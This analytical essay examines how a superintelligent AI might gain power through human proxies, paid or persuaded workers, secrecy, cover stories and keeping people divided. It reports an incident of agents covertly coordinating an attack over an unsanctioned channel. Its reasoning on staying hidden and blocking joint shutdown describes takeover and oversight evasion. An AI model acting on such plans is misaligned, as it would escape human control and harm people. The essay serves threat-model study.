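Arguments based on great leaders have a selection problem, because we remember the ones who succeeded. Many revolutionaries were as determined as Lenin and died in exile. Hitler's first attempt to seize power, a coup in Munich in 1923, put him in prison, and he might be little known today if the Depression had not come. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats the fact that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance as evidence that they weren't just lucky, but plenty of failed plotters wrote down plans too. We would need to know how often such people succeed, and nobody has a complete list of them.

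Even Chenoweth's data have this problem. They include only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people, so the success rates leave out attempts that never grew that large.

Individual leaders do matter. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared 59 assassinations of national leaders with nearly 200 serious attempts that failed, where luck often decided whether the leader survived. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after one survived. But these leaders already had power, so the study is little help in understanding how people gain it.

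Selection bias also weakens the sceptic's case. Aum is famous because it did something horrifying, and a movement that quietly gets what it wants attracts less attention. The failures also all involved people with only human abilities. Even if just one in 1,000 would-be dictators succeeds with those abilities, a superintelligence might give its proxies much better odds.

Each proxy's chance of success matters more than the number of proxies. Suppose each has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking over a country, independently of the others. An AI that backed 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each proxy also had a 1% chance of exposing the AI, an AI backing 1,000 would almost certainly be caught. With 50 proxies, it would have a 61% chance of staying hidden but only a 5% chance of at least one success. If it could raise each proxy's chance of success to one in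 20, its chance of at least one success with 50 proxies would rise to 92%.

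## Which obstacles to joint action could an AI remove?

An AI could keep in touch with every follower in a way no human leader can, so we can't tell from the record of human leaders how many people an AI could keep working together. It would probably help most where human organisers lack information or time, and less where people want something in return or have good reason to doubt the organiser.

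| Obstacle | What an AI could do about it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Talk to everyone at once | People have limited time to listen |
| Knowing what people want | Ask everyone and draft compromises | Some disagreements are real, and people hide opinions |
| Assurance | Collect promises that depend on other people's promises | Many people who promise don't turn up |
| Monitoring | Check everyone's work all day | Some work is hard to judge |
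| Pay | Earn, raise or steal money | The wage bill is large |
| Credible promises | Pay weekly or in advance | Nobody can sue an AI |
| Trust | Get to know each person | Many people distrust an AI manager |
| Fatigue | Arrange rest and find replacements | People still get ill, get bored or find better jobs |

### Attention and agreement

It would take about 200 full-time human managers to talk with each of the 10,000 builders for ten minutes a day. An AI could hold all these conversations at once, but the builders would still spend about 2% of an eight-hour day on them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the same limit in online discussions, where AI can combine thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. It explores letting an AI represent each person instead. That would save time, but a builder may not feel bound to work weekends if only his AI agreed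 to it.

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the AI revises it.

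*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in AI-mediated discussions in April and May 2023, and that their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference, but unlike a human mediator, an AI could serve a thousand groups at the same time.

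A group can endorse a statement without agreeing on a plan. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, "common ground" can mean only a clear account of where a group agrees and where it doesn't. Such an account would help the two engineers who disagree about the cooling water, but someone would still have to choose where the water comes from. The tool would also be useful to a manipulator. If a group would accept any of five plans, the AI that drafts the statement can propose the one it prefers, and nobody will feel overruled.

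People have to accept the mediator, though. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. But they were judging the idea and hadn't seen anything the AI wrote.

### Will the others come?

An AI could ask people how many others they would need to see before joining in, and then collect promises that count only if enough people make them. Kickstarter works like this, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. In Granovetter's crowd that stalled at one rioter, nobody needed more than 99 others, so all 100 would have joined if each had known that the rest were coming. They could have learned this from conditional promises without anyone going first.

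But people can easily promise to act and then not do it. If they kept their promises as rarely as the Hong Kong students followed through on their plans to march in 2016, an AI would need five or six promises for every person who took part. It would also have to convince people that its count was honest, when it had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

AI agents have organised at least one real gathering. In 2025, the nonprofit Sage gave a group of them the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. Only 23 people came to the event, which was held in a park in San Francisco, and a human volunteer helped to run it.

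There is better evidence that software can reduce free riding. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues had groups of 16 people play a game for real money, in which players could pay to benefit the people they were connected to. An AI recommended which connections to make or break. By the end, players cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. The AI moved people who had stopped cooperating into small neighbourhoods of cooperators instead of cutting them off.

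The AI got people to cooperate much more without changing anyone's opinion of the project, which counts against the sceptic's view. But the games were short, and the players didn't have a better job to go to.

### Watching the work

Holmström's theorem about teams assumes that nobody can see how hard each member works. An AI with cameras and access to everyone's files often could, though it might not use this information well.

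The most detailed public example is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and held about 20 job interviews. According to Success, Luna updated the staff handbook after finding camera footage of an employee checking a phone during a slow hour.

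Luna was much less effective when an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissing the employee only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that on another occasion, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

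Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff. It was down $62,000 after four months. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," said Kaia Rivera, an employee.

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. Publicity must be part of the purpose, but Andon Labs has published many of Luna's failures, which makes its account easier to believe.

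A superintelligence presumably wouldn't forget its own rules, so Luna's poor memory is weak evidence about one. The help Luna received from people is more relevant, because a smarter agent would still need it. People signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

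In a small trial at a company called Student Marketing Agency, an AI manager did about as well as a human one. According to a 2024 BBC report, the AI got people to plan their day in advance 44% of the time, the human manager 45%, and the two together 72%. Jayani reports in JadeTimes that 26 of the company's 83 employees took part, in three groups. Each group had fewer than ten people, so luck could explain much of the difference.

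Software already directs far larger workforces. More than seven million drivers and couriers used Uber's app in 2024, and the app selects which trips to offer them. This is probably the best evidence that an AI could direct a huge number of people. But Uber pays drivers and couriers for each trip, and one late driver doesn't hold up the others the way a late welder may hold up everyone who lays cables.

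### Finding people and keeping them

An AI might be very good at recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

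The number of people still in the job after 30 days rose by 17%, almost the same as the rise in the number who started. So the AI interviews seem to have brought in more people who suited the job, without making them any more likely to stay.

People may be less comfortable with an AI boss than with an AI interviewer. HKUST (2025) describes a study in which 400 US employees imagined working as delivery drivers under either an AI or a human manager, with the same pay and monitoring. They trusted the AI much less. But they were only imagining the job, and someone who needs the money might work for an AI anyway.

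That seems to be true of small jobs. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as collecting a parcel or holding a sign. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a gimmick. According to The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents at around that time, or roughly 1,000 workers per agent. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now claims more than 787,000 profiles.

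Much less work seems to have been done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on February 20, 2026. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker in any of their positions. But the 303 listings had received 50,953 applications, for jobs with a median price of $25 per worker. Many people are evidently willing to do a small job for an employer they know nothing about.

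It is hard to tell how many of these employers are AIs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare found 676 of 779 listings labeled "human" and 72 labeled as coming from agents. The labels are unreliable, because Mehta and Deshkumar found that all 99 listings posted through software channels were labeled "human". People can use those channels too, so AIs may not have posted those 99 listings.

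RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. One worker earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the employer was a human artist testing the site. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rightly calls for measurements from other platforms and later dates before anyone generalises about how common such hiring is.

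Keeping people for three years would be harder than finding them for an afternoon. An AI never gets tired, so it could check on each builder, notice exhaustion and have a replacement ready. But it could also wear people out. Luna regularly messaged its staff late at night and at weekends. Andon Market hasn't been open long enough to show whether people will work for an AI for years.

### Half a billion dollars a year

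An AI that can't persuade people to work for nothing can pay them. At $50,000 a year each, 10,000 people would cost

10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million a year

The three-year project would therefore need $1.5 billion for wages, not counting taxes, materials or machinery. Persuasion would cost far less, since even the higher estimate for persuading 10,000 voters, $750,000, is only what the builders would earn in about three hours. But persuading someone to vote a certain way is not the same as getting them to build for three years, which is what the wages would pay for.

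Persuasion could still save the AI money. If belief in the project made people willing to work for 20% less, the AI would save $100 million a year. Persuasion might save more by reducing turnover, since at Hanford's turnover rate the AI would have to hire about 2,000 people every month.

An AI would then need to get $1.5 billion and keep it, which it could try to do by theft. In February 2025, hackers stole about that much from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of it was frozen, so stolen money can be hard to recover. But it isn't easy to spend on a large building site, because suppliers, banks and tax authorities want to know who is paying.

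People have also given money to an AI because of what it wrote. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. A cryptocurrency that the chatbot promoted was briefly worth more than $1 billion, although the chatbot held a small part of it. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after its money.

An honest business would attract less suspicion, and a superintelligence might run one extremely well. That would take time, and Luna's results suggest that agents in 2026 were still far from running a business that well.

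### Who would enforce its promises?

Workers also need to believe that they will be paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it is unclear who is bound by its contracts and whom an unpaid worker could sue.

RentAHuman says it holds payments in escrow, which means a third party keeps the money until the worker has finished. But when a researcher who studied the marketplace applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, the employer never accepted the application or paid. Escrow also suits a parcel delivery much better than three years of construction, because someone has to hold the money for all that time and judge whether the work is good enough.

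Paying every week would limit how much the builders could lose. A builder on $50,000 a year who stops work as soon as a payment is late loses about $960. The AI would then have a good reason to keep paying for as long as it needed the builders.

This doesn't work for promises about the distant future. Suppose an AI promises people wealth and high positions once it is in control. If it takes control, it will no longer need their help, and no court will be able to make it keep its promise. People who understood this would want their reward in advance.

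The AI could instead act through a company with human owners, as Luna does. Workers could sue the company, and banks would deal with it. But the owners would have a legal right to the money and could dismiss the AI, so it would have to keep their support.

### Attachment to chatbots

Some people might work for an AI without pay because they are fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts and found that some people depended on GPT-4o for their work and others felt a strong personal bond with it. Losing the choice of model helped turn their separate complaints into a joint protest.

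OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Roughly 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it. The campaign had lasted six months by the time OpenAI retired the model, which is quite long for an online protest. Press coverage and public posts document it well, but most supporters had to do little, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned it.

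Reports of people who spread messages for a chatbot persona are stranger and much less reliable. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found users who believed they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. Some posted its manifestos or text meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and some set up online communities.

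Lopez did not take a systematic sample, and some users may have been playing a role, so nobody knows how many were sincerely involved. The communities mostly exchanged texts, and she did not document any of them completing a large joint project. But their members did unpaid work for a persona that probably had no long-term plan, and an AI with a plan might have got them to do more.

The number of potential recruits is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. If one in 100 of them gave up their job for the AI, it would have 12,000 full-time followers.

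That "one in 100" is a guess, and it may be far too high. The followers would also live all over the world, and few would be welders. Like the Unification Church's recruits, they might bring in few friends. Attachment therefore seems more likely to give an AI a scattered group of helpers than a construction crew, although some of them might have money or useful jobs.

An AI that many people trusted could also help strangers work together. They might cooperate because the same adviser vouches for each of them, which could save some of the years that organisations spend building trust. But they would all depend on one source, so a single discovered lie could undermine cooperation across the group. If each of 10,000 workers had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the AI in a serious lie, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

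### Rivals, and workers with other plans

A sceptic can reply that everyone else would have these tools too. A government could use its own AI to trace the money, and a competing employer could use one to find the best welders and offer them more. This reply is weaker if one AI is far ahead of all the others, but even then a welder could accept a higher wage elsewhere and the police could close a building site without a superintelligence's help.

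The workers could also bargain. With 250 working days a year, the project would pay $2 million in wages every day. If 50 specialist welders stopped work for a week and nobody else could continue without them, the AI would pay $10 million in wages for no work, or $200,000 for each welder. The welders could demand a large bonus, and it would make sense for the AI to pay it. The AI could protect itself by training substitutes, at extra cost, or by replacing people with machines where possible.

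People can turn an organiser's system against it. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same moment. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched the apps back on and collected the higher price. A more intelligent system would have detected the trick sooner, but it would still have depended on the drivers.

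## Would an AI need a large group that knows its purpose?

The difficulty of running a 10,000-person project protects us only from plans that need one. An AI might get by with a handful of people in important jobs, or with thousands who think they are working on something else. It might replace people with machines. Or it might only need people to fail to stop it, in which case their trouble acting together would help it.

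### A few people in the right places

If an AI worked through a chief executive or a general, it would only have to persuade that person, as with a dictator. The staff would never need to hear its arguments.

A persuader that sometimes fails is also much more likely to win over everyone in a small group than in a large one. If an AI has a 90% chance of persuading each person, independently of the others, it will win over all five members of a committee 59% of the time, and everyone in a group of 100 about once in 38,000 attempts. Committee members who take advice from the same AI may also make the same mistakes, which would make all five easier to win over than this calculation suggests.

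Human criminals sometimes need to deceive only one person. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were all deepfakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers. But he already had the authority to make those transfers, and the fraud was discovered when he checked with head office.

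More shocking orders meet more resistance. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. OpenAI's board also met resistance when it dismissed Altman.

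An AI would therefore do better to persuade leaders to use their ordinary powers. A chief executive can approve a data centre, cancel an audit or give AI agents access to more of the company's systems. Boards, auditors and regulators review some of these decisions, but most look like normal business, and the people who would object may not hear about them in time. This is the best version of the argument that an AI would need only a few people.

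One critic of takeover scenarios doubts that an AI could rely on a human "front man", because it would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal. The critic argues that leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan inspired loyalty through their presence, speeches and achievements, and that an AI communicating by text or video might not manage this. Bribery would be a poor substitute because governments can freeze accounts, and an AI that controlled its own territory would face blockades and sanctions. The critic adds that even Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than a new AI would start with, has great trouble getting his way.

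The doubt that text alone can persuade people looks weaker now that AI has out-persuaded professional canvassers by typing, though getting people to donate a few pence is much easier than winning the loyalty of an army. The point about dependence still holds. Papen helped make Hitler chancellor, expecting to control him, and found that he couldn't.

### Working without knowing why

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Ordinary businesses also get a lot of work from people who have no idea what it is for. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) pointed out that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch. Loggers, graphite miners and paint makers each do their own part, and most never think about pencils. Orders and prices coordinate their work. An AI that could place orders could get work done the same way, and its suppliers wouldn't have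 to share its purpose or know that their customer was an AI.

A cover story can hide the purpose of something conspicuous. In the early 1970s, the CIA wanted to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. A shipyard in Pennsylvania built a ship about 190 metres long for the job, and the cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes wanted it to mine metals from the seabed. The ship recovered part of the submarine before newspapers exposed the operation in early 1975.

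Some people at the CIA and in Hughes's company had to know the truth, because they planned the operation. An AI could do the planning itself, so perhaps no human would need to know.

Keeping workers ignorant of the purpose has drawbacks, though. The soldiers who did calculations for Feynman at Los Alamos worked much better once they knew what the calculations were for. People who don't know the aim can't notice when the specifications fail to serve it, so the AI would have to catch those mistakes itself. It would also need a cover story that satisfied inspectors, banks and suppliers for years.

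Unwitting workers would also expect to be paid in full, so the 10,000 builders would still cost $500 million a year.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

If some people did have to know the AI's purpose, one of them might reveal it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model of this risk. Grimes built it to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

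Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of revealing it in any given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance of exposure by year t is then

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

He sets p at 4.09 in a million. If the conspirators accept a 5% risk of exposure, about 2,520 people can keep the secret for five years, 1,257 for ten years, or 125 for a century. If all 10,000 builders knew an AI's secret purpose for three years, the risk would be about 11%.

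An 89% chance that 10,000 people keep a secret is probably far too high, because Grimes chose a very low p on purpose. He wanted his case against conspiracy theories to hold even if conspirators were unusually discreet. He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by then.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million |
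|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 did, p would be about 123 in a million, and the five-year limit would fall from 2,520 people to 84. With the FBI figure, the limit would be 42.

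The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, making people look more talkative than they are, because all three secrets came out and secrets that are still safe can't be in the data. Grimes accepts this but thinks his inflated head counts matter more. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, had nearly 10,000 staff at its peak, and the public learned little about its main achievement for about 30 years. With Grimes's p, a secret shared by 10,000 people has only about a 30% chance of lasting that long. But many of the staff knew only their own small part, and the law bound them to silence.

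A reader comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out a mistake in how the article handled groups that shrink over time. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had ever come out went down, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula. The figures above did not change, because they assume a group of constant size. Another reader objected that nobody can get a general value of p from three cases when one gives a value more than 50 times the others. That objection seems right, and it makes the model more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

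The formula also caps the yearly rate at 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year never rises above 63%, even if a million people are all certain to talk. The cap hardly affects small groups. The model also assumes that a leak is as likely in the tenth year as in the first, though people who are getting old or have fallen out with their colleagues may be more likely to talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* later reused the model.

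Only people who know the secret count towards N. If five people know what a site with 10,000 workers is really for, N is 5, and even with the FBI's p the risk of a leak over three years is below 0.4%. A large workforce is therefore much less of a safeguard than it seems. But the other workers aren't keeping a secret, so they will talk freely about anything odd they see. Grimes leaves out the chance that an outsider works out the truth from what they say.

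Recruiting the five insiders is risky too. If one person in 20 agrees to help, the AI has to approach about 100 people, and 95 of them will refuse after hearing something about the plan. A much more persuasive AI would leave fewer of these witnesses, which may help it more than being able to influence a crowd.

Exposure also doesn't always end a project. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance programme in 2013, and Congress has since renewed the law behind it more than once. A leak would stop an AI only if the people who heard about it were able and willing to act.

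### Replacing people with machines

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups argue that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to keep essential services running. Any of them can refuse, as the tsar's soldiers did in 1917. If AI systems and robots did these jobs, a small group that controlled them could seize power and keep it without anyone else's consent.

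The systems might be openly loyal to a president or chief executive, or their developers might have secretly trained them to serve someone. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves. In all these cases, the danger comes from humans using AI, but people who lost the power to refuse to cooperate would be just as exposed to an AI acting for itself. The plotters would be exposed too, because they would have to trust the machines that put them in power and would have few loyal soldiers or officials to monitor those machines.

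This argument is convincing about what obedient machines would change, but it assumes the machines can do the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI systems could run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on, and keep expanding, even if every human died. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Cotra had called five to ten years plausible in an earlier essay, *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

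Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so smarter AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also a serious problem. Robot hands are far less sensitive than human ones, and a robot isn't worth having if its elbow motor has to be replaced every week. Six years before the interview, he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere, but they still haven't.

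Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will need less of it. Lee's examples come from years when AI was much less capable, so they may be a poor guide to how fast the AI controlling the robots will improve. They are better evidence of how long it takes to build factories and make machines reliable.

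The critic who doubted the front man similarly argues that new weapons take years to produce. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. A reply to the critic compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who finishes a video game far faster than other good players without cheating. But speedrunners get that fast by playing the same game thousands of times, which is the slow practice the critic thinks intelligence can't replace.

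An AI could still rely on some people. Cotra asks Lee to imagine a population of AIs that needs only 1,000 unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AIs tell them. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, since somebody has to be at the mine in Chile and somebody else has to climb the telephone poles. Cotra guesses that sustaining AI now takes tens of millions of people. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few defectors or coerced people could be enough for a takeover.

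AI agents might also act together more easily than people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate breakouts but found that about 700 of 1,200 agents had worked together on the attack. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually.

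No human organiser could get 700 strangers to do skilled work together that quickly. The agents didn't need to earn a living and had no other jobs. Still, about 500 of them didn't join the attack, and all the work took place on computers. Cotra describes the teams' strategies as cheating, which is different from an attempt to seize power. A month before the attack, METR (2026) had reported that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. We can learn little about building sites from the incident, but it makes it risky to assume that AIs will have as much trouble organising themselves as people do.

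### Keeping people apart

As long as AI depends on tens of millions of people, they could in principle stop it by refusing to work. In his newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark treats progress towards self-sustaining AI as a measure of how fast humans are losing this leverage. But the leverage only works if many people refuse together. If the staff of one power station walk out, the AI can buy electricity elsewhere, and the staff lose their wages.

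The collective action problem would therefore help an AI that only had to prevent joint resistance. The AI could also achieve a lot with little effort. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, it could stop the whole riot by persuading the right person to hold back.

How much this helps the AI depends on how many people must cooperate to resist it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some shared benefits depend on the weakest contributor. A sea wall around an island, for example, is only as good as its lowest stretch. Suppose ten countries must all agree to switch off a dangerous system. If each has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 60%. If an AI's arguments lower each country's chance to 80%, that falls to 11%. But if any six of the ten are enough, the chance of success is still 97%. If a single company can switch the system off, the AI has to win over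 or deceive everyone there who could give the order.

One writer expects AI persuasion tools to do gradual damage of this kind. Chatbots, news feeds and software that coaches people through an argument could strengthen rival ideologies and make society worse at noticing and solving problems. The writer calls this speculation and doesn't expect the tools to drive the world insane. The writer also expects ideologies to become fewer, larger and more united. That would make conflict between them more dangerous, but an AI trying to divide people might not want it, because one large movement that turned against the AI would be a stronger opponent than a dozen small ones.

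Attempts to divide people have had mixed results. In May 2016, two Facebook pages run from Russia called opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up on both sides, but only a few dozen in total. The advertising cost about $200, according to Senator Richard Burr. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared Americans' exposure to the same Russian organisation's Twitter posts with changes in their opinions, and found no meaningful link with polarisation or voting. Most of the posts had reached a small group of people who were already strongly partisan.

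Threats can also unite people quickly. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the America First Committee had around 800,000 members who wanted to keep the United States out of the war. The day after the attack, the House of Representatives voted 388 to 1 for war, and within a week the committee had decided to disband. In Finland, where no one had achieved a comparable shift in decades of debate, support for joining NATO rose from about 30% in January 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, to 76% in May.

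These were sudden attacks by an obvious enemy. People have been much worse at uniting against dangers that are slow or disputed. COVID-19 threatened everyone, but within a year Americans were divided by party over masks and vaccines. Unity after an attack can fade too. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% after September 11, 2001, but most of that gain was gone within two years.

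An AI that wanted to keep people divided would therefore try to look useful, or at least avoid looking like an enemy, until it no longer needed them. It would have to avoid obvious mistakes for a long time, possibly decades if Lee is right about robots. Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get.
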